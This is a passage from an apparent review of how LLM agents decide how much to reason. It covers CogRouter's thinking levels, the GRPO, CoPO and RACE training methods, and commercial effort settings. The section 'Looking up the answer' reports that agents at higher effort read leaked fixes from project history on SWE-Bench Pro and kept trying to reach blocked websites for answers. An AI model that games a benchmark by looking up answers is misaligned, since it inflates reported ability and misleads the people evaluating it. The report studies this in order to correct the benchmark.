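GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 31 points, while Gemini lost almost nothing. With set fields, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores also varied widely with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of about 20 points across prompts. Tam and colleagues conclude that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more.

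At least three different things can go wrong here, and only one of them is a cost of writing in tags.

A model asked to use a set format may produce output that can't be parsed. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on maths problems when asked for JSON, but 23.4% when the prompt also set the fields. About 60% of its JSON answers to these problems had parsing errors, so most of the drop probably reflects malformed text rather than worse maths. Tam and colleagues found that asking a model to repair such answers improved the scores. An agent's harness could also ask for repairs, though a broken action might use up a step first.

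A required format may also stop the model from reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's JSON mode forces the model to produce valid JSON, but in these tests it didn't enforce an order for the fields. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning every time, so whatever it wrote in the reasoning field could only be a rationalisation. Its low score on this task reflects the loss of accuracy from answering without reasoning first.

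The tags and fields themselves still lowered some models' scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost those 31 points on the maths problems even though well under 1% of its XML answers had parsing errors. The model had to keep track of the required structure while working on the problem, and perhaps it did both less well.

The problem largely goes away when the model reasons first and formats later. Tam and colleagues had models answer in free text and then convert that answer into the required structure. Most scored nearly the same as with free text alone. GPT-4o mini, the newest model they tested, also did well with a later OpenAI feature that guarantees the output has the specified fields. It scored 91.7% on the maths problems, compared with 94.6% for free text, and on the last-letter task it scored three points higher with the structure than without it.

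A required output format can help when the task is to choose from a fixed list. In a medical test with 49 possible diagnoses, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the restriction prevents errors in selecting the answer. An ALFWorld agent also picks its actions from a list, so putting the action in tags may be harmless or useful even if structuring the reasoning is harmful.

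At Levels 2 to 4, CogRouter's format avoids the worst of these problems because the reasoning comes before the action and each field holds ordinary sentences. But it has more fields than the formats Tam and colleagues tested, and the model has to fill them in again at every step. These experiments don't show how that affects performance over a task with 30 or 100 steps.

Yao and colleagues saw a possible drawback of structure in 2022, on questions that the model could answer by searching Wikipedia. They read 50 failed attempts by ReAct and 50 by a model that only wrote out its reasoning. Faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of the other model's. They blamed the fixed alternation of thoughts, actions and observations, which they said made the reasoning less flexible. But they also counted getting stuck repeating thoughts and actions as faulty reasoning, and that failure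 is more likely in an agent that acts. ReAct also invented facts far less often, and overall accuracy was similar, at 27.4% for ReAct and 29.4% for reasoning alone.

### The missing test of the four levels

The simplest experiment on thinking levels would give an untrained model the four-level prompt and count the tasks it completes. Yang and colleagues don't include this experiment in either of their results tables. The untrained models in their main comparison used a ReAct prompt, except in some runs that used a related method called Reflexion.

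In CogRouter's main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B completed 26.5% of tasks on average with the ReAct prompt and 82.3% after CogRouter's training. This doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the second agent also had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The improvement could have come almost entirely from that training.

Their tables also don't include an untrained agent in direct mode. Yang and colleagues call GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 "non-thinking" models, which they say respond immediately, but the ReAct prompt included an instruction for both to write a thought before every action. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether an untrained model does better with a short thought than with none.

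Level 3 asks the model to reflect on its recent actions, and the Reflexion runs give a hint of how well that might work. In Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a summary of what went wrong and tries again with that summary in its prompt. Yang and colleagues allowed three attempts per task. On ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 13.0% with ReAct to 18.5% with Reflexion, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 50.5% to 42.5% despite the extra attempts. Asking a small model to reflect doesn't reliably help it, at least when it reflects after a whole failed attempt.

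For one version of the training data, Yang and colleagues let GPT-4o pick the thinking level at each step, and it strongly favoured Levels 2 and 3. This may suggest which levels an untrained agent would choose, but GPT-4o was annotating runs whose actions it already knew, and it might choose differently as an agent. Its preference resembles the fixed habits that Paglieri and colleagues saw when they asked models to plan only when necessary. An untrained agent might write a medium-length trace at almost every step, in which case letting it choose the level would make little difference.

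An untrained model can probably follow the format at least sometimes. In one ablation, Yang and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and started reinforcement learning from the original model. That agent earned a reward only if it completed a task with every tag in place, so it must have done this occasionally to have any successes to learn from. Its success rate before the first update would be close to the missing success rate for prompting without training.

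The test would take little compute because it requires no training. A researcher could take one model, turn off any native reasoning, and run it on the same tasks in direct mode, with a ReAct prompt, with a free choice of the four levels, and with each level forced throughout. If the free choice did no better than the best forced level, the model would gain nothing from choosing. The researcher would need a fairly large sample, because with the 200 tasks per environment that Yang and colleagues used, two equally good agents with success rates near 50% could easily differ by five points or more by chance.

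## Training a model to choose its thinking level

Paglieri and colleagues found that untrained models are poor at deciding when to think. CogRouter first uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to write at all four thinking levels, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it which level to use.

The resulting agent completes many more tasks than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point, and it writes less than half as much. Yang and colleagues attribute both results to the agent matching its thinking to each step, but their ablations suggest that much of the gain in success may have another cause.

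### Fine-tuning on random levels

GPT-4o writes the training traces for actions it has already taken. Yang and colleagues decide which kind of trace it writes by drawing one of the four levels at random for each step, which gives each level about a quarter of the steps. The model learns to produce the whole output by minimising

L = −E[Σᵢ log π(ℓᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ | sᵢ)]

where the sum runs over the steps of a run.

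A randomly drawn level does not depend on how hard the step is. In the one complete training example that Yang and colleagues print, the agent has just started a task to boil water. A plan might be useful here, but the example uses Level 1, so the model learns to write the fixed sentence and then "open door to kitchen". The observation lists that door as already open. Successful runs can include wasted steps like this one, and fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate them too.

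Before reinforcement learning, agents usually perform better when trained on levels chosen by GPT-4o than on random levels. With Llama 3.1 8B, agents trained on GPT-4o's choices completed 65.8% of tasks on average, compared with 40.8% for random levels. But GPT-4o tends to choose the middle levels, and this tendency persists in the agent after reinforcement learning. The Qwen agent that started from GPT-4o's choices ended up using Level 3 on 92.1% of ALFWorld steps and almost never used Levels 1 and 4. Agents trained on random levels perform worse at first but still try all four levels.

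### GRPO and the drift to Level 4

The standard method for the second stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives each of the eight attempts at a task an advantage, which is a score relative to the rest of the group:

A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R)

R is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the tokens in each attempt. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

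GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so a long evaluation written before walking through an open door gets as much credit as the plan that led the agent to the thermometer.

After Yang and colleagues applied GRPO to their fine-tuned Qwen model, the agent used Level 4 on 76.8% of its ALFWorld steps. They call this a collapse. Their explanation is that attempts with more deep thinking tend to succeed more often, so GRPO makes Level 4 more likely at every step, including steps that don't need it. The reward has no length penalty, so unnecessary thinking doesn't reduce it.

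If that explanation is right, the drift to Level 4 is evidence that long traces help. Yang and colleagues also support this with an experiment in which they trained separate agents that could each use only one level, using fine-tuning and then GRPO. On ALFWorld, the Level 1 agent completed 76.5% of tasks with 357 tokens per task, and the Level 4 agent completed 86.5% with 4,641. This comparison is fairer than forcing one trained agent to switch levels, because both agents had practice with their own format. The ten-point gap is probably too large to be chance, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the traces' length from that of their content.

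A newer method, Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), assigns credit more finely by comparing what different attempts did in the same state. It gives each action a second score based on how soon the attempt succeeded afterwards. That score can be badly wrong. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at a shopping task that both click the correct flavour on the same page. One finishes in 8 steps, while the other goes back to browse and finishes in 23. GiGPO gives the same click an advantage of 3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one.

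GiGPO didn't prevent the collapse either. The Qwen agent trained with it used Level 4 on 76.6% of ALFWorld steps and more than 90% of ScienceWorld steps.

### Dividing the credit among levels

CogRouter replaces GRPO with Cognition-aware Policy Optimization (CoPO). For each step of a successful attempt, CoPO generates a trace at every level while keeping the observation and the action fixed. If the agent wrote a Level 3 reflection and then went to the greenhouse, that step becomes four training examples that all end with "go to greenhouse". CoPO then divides the credit among the traces based on how confidently the model predicts the action after each one.

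Take one step, and let k be a level from 1 to 4. The confidence at level k is the average log-probability of the N tokens in the action:

C_k = (1/N) Σₙ log π(aₙ | s, ℓ_k, t_k, a₁…aₙ₋₁)

CoPO compares the four values by subtracting their mean μ and dividing by their standard deviation σ:

z_k = (C_k − μ) / σ

It turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

g_k = exp(m·z_k) / Σⱼ exp(m·zⱼ)

A larger m concentrates the credit on the most confident levels. Yang and colleagues use m = 2. The advantage for each version of the step is then

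A_k = g_k · A if the attempt succeeded, and A if it failed.

CoPO leaves failed attempts as they were, with a single trace per step and the full negative advantage.

In this invented example, σ is the population standard deviation. The second column gives each average log-probability as a typical probability per token.

| Level | C_k | Probability per token | z_k | Weight g_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
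| 1 | −0.9 | 0.41 | −1.63 | 0.003 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

If the attempt's advantage was 1.73, Levels 3 and 4 get about 0.79 each, Level 2 gets 0.15 and Level 1 gets almost nothing. Levels 3 and 4 tie even though a Level 4 trace is longer. Because neither the reward nor these formulas penalize length, CoPO does not directly favor the shorter of two equally good levels. It can reduce token use only if short traces predict the action at least as well as long ones.

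Dividing by σ also removes the size of the differences. If the four values were −0.009, −0.005, −0.003 and −0.003, the weights would be the same, even though the model would predict the action with more than 99% probability per token at every level. On an easy step, CoPO may therefore strongly favour one level because of a difference that has no practical effect on the agent's actions.

According to the appendix, Yang and colleagues also generate the traces with the same prompts as in fine-tuning, which include the action. A trace at Levels 2 to 4 should therefore end by naming the action, which makes the action very easy to predict. Level 1 lacks this help, so one would expect it to lose most of these comparisons. Yang and colleagues say, in discussing one of their ablations, that minimal thinking produces lower confidence. Yet the trained agent uses Level 1 more than any other level.

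Both can be true if Level 1 is less confident on hard steps and slightly more confident on routine ones, where tiny differences in confidence determine the weights. A table of average confidence by level and type of step would show whether this happens, but the paper doesn't report one.

CoPO also doesn't identify which actions mattered, which is the problem GiGPO was designed to solve. It divides credit among ways of thinking before an action, but the four weights add up to 1 at every step of a successful attempt, so each step still gets the same total credit. If the agent opens a door that is already open and later completes the task, CoPO rewards that useless action after all four kinds of trace.

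### Success rates and token use

The table shows the average success rate over ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, in percent, and the average number of tokens the agent wrote per task.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B success | Tokens | Llama 3.1 8B success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on random levels | 46.3 | 3,778 | 40.8 | 3,637 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.3 | 4,367 | 67.3 | 4,849 |
| Fine-tuning, then GiGPO | 67.5 | 3,779 | 76.8 | 5,382 |
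| AdaptThink (thinking on or off) | 63.0 | 1,343 | 62.5 | 1,637 |
| CogRouter | 82.3 | 1,641 | 81.0 | 888 |

With Qwen, CogRouter's success rate was 14 percentage points higher than GRPO's, and it used 62% fewer tokens. The gain was larger on ScienceWorld (from 53.0% to 72.0%) than on ALFWorld (from 83.5% to 92.5%). The 14-point difference is much larger than expected from chance in 400 test tasks. But Yang and colleagues give a single figure for each method, with no spread across repeated training runs, and reinforcement learning results can vary between runs.

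With Llama, CogRouter led GiGPO by 4.2 points, which could easily be chance, and its agent wrote one-sixth as much text. In this comparison, choosing a level saved a lot of text but may not have made the agent more successful.

CoPO generates four traces per step, so training took about 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as with GRPO. Training GRPO for that much longer probably wouldn't have closed its gap with CoPO on Qwen, because GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld had levelled off at around 83% by the end of training.

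AdaptThink is the natural test of whether four levels are better than two. In the original work, *AdaptThink* (2025), researchers trained models to choose between thinking and not thinking on single maths problems. Yang and colleagues adapted it to let the agent choose at each step. They added a bonus to the usual reward R:

r = R + 0.05 × (share of steps without thinking)

They attribute its lower success rate partly to having only two modes, since some steps need a level of thinking between the two. But this reward could be responsible for much of the gap. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, seven after thinking at every step and one without thinking. The bonus is then the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO magnifies it by dividing by the standard deviation. The attempt without thinking gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone success would get in a normal group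 of eight. As printed, the formula can therefore teach an agent to stop thinking on tasks it can't yet do.

In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of AdaptThink, in which only successful attempts could earn the bonus for skipping thought. It still did worse than ordinary GRPO on ScienceWorld (64.5% versus 74.6%), so the bonus seems to reduce success somewhat even in this milder form. Neither experiment shows that two levels are too few, because CogRouter also differs from AdaptThink in how it assigns credit. Training CoPO with only Levels 1 and 4 would test the effect of the number of levels directly.

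In Yang and colleagues' tests, CogRouter also beat much larger models, including GPT-4o by 40.3 points and OpenAI's o3, which has native reasoning, by 18.3. But they only prompted those two models, whereas they trained CogRouter's model on 2,420 ALFWorld tasks and 2,120 ScienceWorld tasks before the test. Even plain fine-tuning on 500 runs from each environment raised Qwen's score from 26.5% to 40.8%, close to GPT-4o's 42.0%.

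CogRouter's lead over o3 is not evidence for thinking levels, because a small model can overtake a much larger one on ScienceWorld just by training on it. This holds for newer models too. With a ReAct-style prompt, Cheng and colleagues measured 69.9% on ScienceWorld for GPT-5.5, 59.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 32.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The small Qwen3.5-9B scored 18.5% with the same kind of prompt, but 74.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO, with no training in when to think.

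### When the agent uses each level

After training, the Qwen agent uses a fairly wide mix of thinking levels in ALFWorld, with 55.0% of its steps at Level 1, 18.7% at Level 2, 14.0% at Level 3 and 12.3% at Level 4.

On ScienceWorld, the agent's mix of thinking levels changes during a task. At the start, it uses Level 4 on 21.9% of steps, Level 2 on 26.3% and Level 1 on 48.5%. That leaves about 3% for Level 3, as expected, since the agent has no recent actions to reflect on yet. Level 4 later falls to 6.8%, while Level 1 rises above 80% late in the task and reaches 94.8% at the end. The GRPO agent uses Level 4 on more than half of its steps throughout.

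The mix also varies with task length. Between the shortest and longest groups of ScienceWorld tasks, Level 4 rises from 7.6% to 22.4% and Level 1 falls from 72.6% to 55.4%. However, Yang and colleagues also give 7.6% and 72.6% as the shares for ScienceWorld as a whole. If longer tasks use more Level 4, its overall share must be higher than its share for the shortest tasks, unless nearly all the tasks were short. One of the two sets of figures is probably mislabelled.

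Yang and colleagues interpret the pattern as adaptation to difficulty, but the agent could simply have learned to plan at the beginning and act quickly later. The prompt tells the agent which step it is on, so it could learn this habit without judging how hard any step is. The thermometer run, where the agent moved to Level 3 after finding a locked door, suggests that it responds to events, but that is one chosen example. A better test would use many tasks and compare steps that follow a surprise with steps at the same point that follow a routine result.

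### Whether graded thinking explains the gain

If CogRouter succeeds because it matches the level to the step, agents with a badly unbalanced mix of levels should do much worse. The ablations include several such agents. Those below all use Qwen and CoPO, except the GRPO agent in the last row. Three of them measure confidence differently, using only the action's most probable token, only its least probable token, or the entropy (how spread out the model's predictions are).

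| Agent | ALFWorld success | Most-used level | ScienceWorld success | Most-used level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRouter | 92.5 | Level 1, 55.0% | 72.0 | Level 1, 72.6% |
| Most probable token | 89.0 | Level 1, 65.7% | 69.5 | Level 1, 68.3% |
| Least probable token | 81.5 | Level 1, 92.7% | 67.5 | Level 1, 69.5% |
| Entropy | 79.0 | Level 1, 73.9% | 70.0 | Level 1, 72.0% |
| Weights applied to failures too | 83.0 | Level 1, 83.1% | 66.0 | Level 1, 77.6% |
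| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's levels | 87.5 | Level 3, 92.1% | 62.0 | Level 3, 69.1% |
| No fine-tuning | 86.0 | Level 2, 35.0% | 64.5 | Level 4, 37.3% |
| GRPO | 83.5 | Level 4, 76.8% | 53.0 | Level 4, over 50% |

With 200 tasks per environment, two agents need to differ by about 8 points on ALFWorld, or about 9 on ScienceWorld, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

On ALFWorld, an agent that rarely wrote out its reasoning did about as well as one that usually did. The agent that scored confidence by the least probable token wrote almost no reasoning on 92.7% of its steps and completed 81.5% of the tasks. The agent trained with GRPO wrote a full Level 4 trace on most steps and completed 83.5%, a difference of four tasks out of 200.

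CogRouter did better than both, by 11 and 9 points, possibly because it varied its levels more. But the agent that used Level 3 on 92.1% of its steps came within 5 points of CogRouter, a difference within sampling error. So a nearly fixed level may be almost as good on ALFWorld if the agent learned to use it through CoPO.

The ScienceWorld results are stronger evidence that something other than the mix of levels matters. Every CoPO agent beat GRPO by at least 9 points, including the one that never used Level 1 and the one that used it on 77.6% of steps. The four ways of measuring confidence gave success rates within 4.5 points of each other. There is still some evidence that the mix matters, since CogRouter beat the agent with GPT-4o's levels by 10 points. But agents with quite different mixes still got most of the improvement over GRPO.

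These agents are all trained on four versions of each successful step. When a Level 4 trace helps the agent find a good action, CoPO also trains the model to take that action after a Level 1, Level 2 or Level 3 trace. The agent may first need long reasoning to find an action, then learn to take it with little or no written reasoning. If so, deep thinking helps mainly during training, by helping the agent find actions to learn.

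The four versions could prevent collapse as well. For one successful step, the training signal on the level number is

A · Σ_k g_k ∇ log π(ℓ_k | s)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This has the same form as supervised fine-tuning on examples in which level k appears with frequency g_k, so it pulls the agent's choice of level towards the weights themselves. With m = 2, no weight can exceed about 0.97, and equal confidence gives every level 0.25. Some variety is thus built into the training, even if confidence is a poor guide to which level a step needs. The pull has limits, because each update can change a token's probability only slightly. That may be why agents that began with almost no Level 1 never learned to use it.

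Yang and colleagues compare different measures of confidence but don't report a version of CoPO without one. A researcher could test whether confidence matters by setting all four weights to 0.25 and leaving the rest of CoPO unchanged.

The CogRouter paper also doesn't report how the trained agent performs when restricted to one level throughout. The single-level agents described earlier are separate models trained with GRPO, so they differ from CogRouter in their training as well as in being limited to one level. If CogRouter's agent kept most of its 92.5% at Level 1, the traces would be contributing little to its performance at test time. If it dropped to, say, 70%, the agent would still need them, though part of the drop might reflect how rarely it had practised Level 1 on hard steps.

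Another useful control would keep the same share of each level but have the harness assign the levels to steps at random. *ARES* (2026) includes a control of this kind for effort settings. Its router, a small separate model, predicts the lowest sufficient effort for each step. This cut reasoning tokens by up to 52.7% compared with constant high effort and lowered success only slightly, while choosing settings at random failed to preserve accuracy. The result suggests that it can matter which steps get more effort, but the study covers web, research and tool-use tasks and uses built-in effort settings, which may behave differently from CogRouter's fields.

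### Later work on when to think

The closest follow-up so far is the method that Cheng and colleagues call RACE (Reasoning Adaptation through Cross-Turn Estimation), released in October 2026. Like CoPO, it uses the average log-probability of actions the agent has already taken, but RACE uses it to find traces that the agent could do without. Starting from the second step of a successful run, it deletes one trace at a time and recalculates the log-probability of that step's action and every later one. The deletion stands only if

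C_before(aⱼ) − C_after(aⱼ) ≤ 0.001

for all of those actions. Because RACE sets a fixed limit instead of dividing by a standard deviation, a trivial difference stays trivial.

RACE also allows for a plan that stays useful over several steps, because the agent's earlier traces remain in its context, as in the original ReAct. Cheng and colleagues checked this by removing all traces after a certain step and having the model regenerate the later actions. Some traces supported only the next action, while others supported several. CogRouter evaluates each step separately, so it can't credit a plan for the thinking it saves later.

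During fine-tuning, the agent learns from the shortened runs. During reinforcement learning, GRPO no longer rewards the traces that RACE marks as unnecessary, and an extra term trains the agent to end its thinking immediately at those steps. This term directly encourages brevity, and CoPO has no equivalent. RACE also has only two modes, thinking and not thinking.

Cheng and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B to compare RACE with ordinary fine-tuning followed by GRPO. They tested on ScienceWorld, WebShop, AppWorld (where agents operate simulated phone and computer applications), and a set of questions that require searching. Token counts refer to reasoning tokens per task.

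| Environment | GRPO success | Tokens | RACE success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6 | 2,073 | 73.3 | 1,403 |
| WebShop | 52.0 | 2,702 | 53.4 | 535 |
| AppWorld | 65.3 | 3,545 | 65.1 | 1,900 |
| Search questions | 35.8 | 2,163 | 35.0 | 822 |

RACE cut reasoning tokens by 32% to 80%, and success barely changed. Its ScienceWorld comparison covers 1,819 tasks, about nine times as many as CogRouter's, so a gain as large as CogRouter's 19 points would very likely have shown up.

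Cheng and colleagues didn't run CogRouter, so four levels might still help in ways that two don't. They also stopped each run after 30 turns, while CogRouter's agents had 100 steps on ScienceWorld. The longest tasks need far more than 30 actions, so no method could finish them, which may hide differences between methods. Because the limits differ, RACE's 73.3% and CogRouter's 72.0% are not comparable. The turn limit is less likely to explain why RACE gained only 1.4 points on WebShop, where tasks are much shorter.

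The trained RACE agent skipped thinking on 69.7% of its ScienceWorld turns, close to CogRouter's 72.6% at Level 1, where the agent acts immediately. When the RACE agent did think, it wrote about twice as much as it had before reinforcement learning. The similar rates from two quite different methods make it more plausible that much of what ordinary agents write is unnecessary, at least after training in the same environment.

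Prompting didn't produce this behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues told the untrained Qwen3.5-9B that it could skip its thoughts, its reasoning tokens per ScienceWorld task fell from 2,210 to 2,126 and its success rate rose from 18.5% to 19.9%. With an optional "think" tool like Anthropic's, its success rate was 19.6%.

*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) describes a trigger based on the model's internal state, which builds up over the turns of a task, rather than on the text of a single question.

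Better credit for actions has also continued to improve success rates, without any thinking levels. AdaStep, which Wang and colleagues propose to correct GiGPO's misleading scores, gives less weight to the score for a state when the results vary mainly because of what happened later. In the shopping example, it gives the correct click a positive advantage in both attempts, 1.07 and 0.35. Across ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, it beat GiGPO by up to 9.36 points. CoPO does not correct the misleading scores, so combining it with AdaStep might work better than either alone.

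## Effort settings built into reasoning models

CogRouter and RACE both retrain the agent's model. People who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't retrain it, but they can send an effort setting such as "low" or "high" with a request.

In tests so far, agents tend to complete more tasks at higher effort settings, but the highest settings often raise the cost with little further improvement. It is less clear how often they make an agent's choices worse.

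### What the developers offer

| Developer | Settings | Default | Turning reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Medium on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.5 | Some models accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra rejects it |
| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, high on the others | Impossible on Opus 5.5, possible on Haiku 5.5 up to high effort |
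| Google | minimal, low, medium, high | Medium on Gemini 3.8 Flash, high on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Impossible on Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Each model accepts only some of its developer's settings. OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode, in which the model does more work on a single answer, and this mode works with any effort setting the model supports. The control described in Google's *Gemini thinking* is called "thinking level", but it is an effort setting in the sense used here because it doesn't prescribe what the model writes.

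According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the effort setting applies to every token in the response, including tool calls as well as thinking. At low effort, Claude tends to combine several operations into one call and go straight to the action. At high effort, it may make more calls and explain its plan first. The effect on ordinary replies is weaker, and Anthropic says effort barely changes their length on Claude Fable 5.2.

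All three developers let the model adjust how much it reasons within a setting. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort setting. Google notes that even "minimal" doesn't guarantee thinking is off. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a model that skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, almost always thinks at high effort, and always thinks at max effort.

None of these settings is a strict token limit. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models took a number of thinking tokens instead of a word (up to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), but the model could use more or fewer. A developer who needs a hard limit has to cap the length of the whole response. If an OpenAI model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the developer pays for the reasoning and may get no answer.

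The same effort level can also mean different amounts of reasoning on different models. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5. It also lowered the default from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, so a developer who upgrades without setting an effort level gets a lower one. A result reported at "high effort" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the model.

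### How a model learns what "high" means

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains Anthropic's approach for users of its coding agent. The model has the same parameters at every effort level. It receives the level as input alongside the prompt, and Anthropic trained it to behave differently at each one.

In the notation used earlier, with e for the effort level:

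tᵢ ~ π(t | sᵢ, e)

aᵢ ~ π(a | sᵢ, e, tᵢ)

Like the level number in CogRouter, the effort setting e is part of the context and influences what the model writes next. The developer supplies e, whereas CogRouter's model writes the level number itself. Because e is still in the context when the model chooses an action, it can change the action without changing the reasoning.

Hallie doesn't describe the training examples or rewards. One way to produce this behaviour would be reinforcement learning with a price on each token that depends on the level:

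r = R − λₑ · n

Here R is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, n is the number of tokens, and λₑ is the penalty per token at effort level e. In an invented example, the model succeeds 70% of the time after 1,000 tokens and 80% of the time after 5,000. With a low-effort penalty of 0.00005 per token, the average reward is 0.65 for the short attempt and 0.55 for the long one, so training favours the short one. With a high-effort penalty of 0.00001, the averages are 0.69 and 0.75, so training favours the long one.

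A model trained this way should still be brief on easy tasks at high effort, since extra tokens would be penalized without improving the result. But if the penalty at high effort were close to zero, little would discourage unnecessary reasoning. The reward that Yang and colleagues used with GRPO also did little to discourage it.

Hallie says that Claude generally doesn't inflate its token use on simple tasks at higher effort, and that Anthropic watches for "overthinking" during training because it makes the model less effective. In her example, Claude plans to check three hypotheses about a bug, and if the first check finds the bug, it will typically drop the other two.

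### Amount versus content

At high effort, a commercial model might cover everything CogRouter's Level 4 requires, or it might use the same number of tokens to check one calculation.

The developer also usually can't read the extra reasoning in full. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens but does not return their text, and Google offers summaries. If an agent set to high effort goes to the greenhouse, the developer may not be able to tell whether it considered going to the living room instead.

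By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have access to their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, but its older models don't. High effort at the start of a conversation helps more if the model can still read the resulting plan later, so the effort setting could affect two models differently just because only one has access to its earlier reasoning.

Developers can add instructions about thinking on top of the effort setting. Anthropic suggests that a harness could append "Please think hard before responding" to planning steps and ask for a direct answer on routine ones. It warns that results depend on the exact wording and recommends changing the effort level first. This is consistent with what Paglieri and colleagues found when they asked untrained models to plan only when necessary, although they tested older models.

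### Success at different settings

The broadest independent comparison is *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* by Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026). They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on two sets of exam-style questions and two agent benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, the agent completes tasks by typing commands into a terminal. In SWE-Bench Pro, it fixes or extends the code of existing software projects. For each model and benchmark, they changed the effort setting and kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same.

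Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but not always. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. All eight models failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, so some of these losses would have happened even without a change in setting. Suppose that GPT-5.6-sol had a 50% chance of solving each of 26 of the 89 tasks at any setting, and always got the same result on the rest. A second run at the same setting would then gain 6.5 tasks and lose 6.5 on average. If effort made no difference, 13 changed results would split at least as unevenly as eight to five 58% of the time.

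The question benchmarks have more attempts but a similar problem. Sun and colleagues counted a question as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Inkling, an open model, solved 16 more science questions at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four attempts on five questions that it had solved at low. A model with a constant 25% chance per attempt would fail all four about 32% of the time, so it could easily solve a question at low effort and fail it at medium without getting worse at it.

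They acknowledge that the reversals may be noise. When they analysed four runs per task on another coding benchmark, reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. They argue that the losses still matter because a user gets one run, not the average. But the user can't know beforehand which tasks the higher setting will lose, so the setting with the better average is still the better choice if cost doesn't matter.

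Anthropic's advice also suggests that the gains flatten near the top effort settings. It tells developers using Claude Fable 5.2 to start at high, because that setting already provides most of the gain and the gains above it are uneven. It describes max as slower and more expensive than xhigh, often for only a small gain. Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens, so it has no obvious reason to understate the benefit of higher settings.

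Reducing effort can still hurt performance. In one experiment in *ARES*, an agent based on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, did nearly 20% worse with low effort at every step than with high effort.

### Looking up the answer

Part of the improvement on SWE-Bench Pro came from the model reading the correct fix, not from better reasoning. The original test environment contained each project's history, which could include the fix. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

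Sun and colleagues built a corrected version of the environment without the history and with restricted internet access. The agent still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked it. At xhigh, its success rate was 77.3% in the original environment and 59.1% in the corrected one. All eight models did worse in the corrected environment at their highest effort setting.

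Some of that drop may have occurred because the restrictions blocked legitimate searches for documentation, or because agents that kept trying blocked websites had less time for the code. But the large rise in lookups means higher effort changed what the agent tried to do. A benchmark that leaks its answers can therefore make higher effort look more useful than it is.

### What higher effort costs

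To compare costs fairly, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every setting. Low effort was enough for these tasks, at least in the runs they recorded. On Terminal-Bench, raising effort from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost by 2.51 for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.04 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. The largest increase over the lowest setting, across all models and benchmarks, was 42-fold.

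Longer reasoning accounts for only part of the increase in cost. An agent sends its history back to the model at every step, so each additional step adds to the input the developer pays for. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol made an average of 14.7 model calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. Its input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60, accounting for about 44% of the total increase.

These figures seem to conflict with Hallie's claim that higher effort generally doesn't inflate token use on simple tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier than a budget the model adjusts to the task. Both accounts could be partly right, since Claude at higher effort may use fewer tokens on easy tasks than on hard ones, but still three times as many as it would use on the easy tasks at low effort. A Terminal-Bench task that a model solves at every setting may also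 not be simple in Hallie's sense, and an extra check may be sensible when the agent can't know that its first answer was correct.

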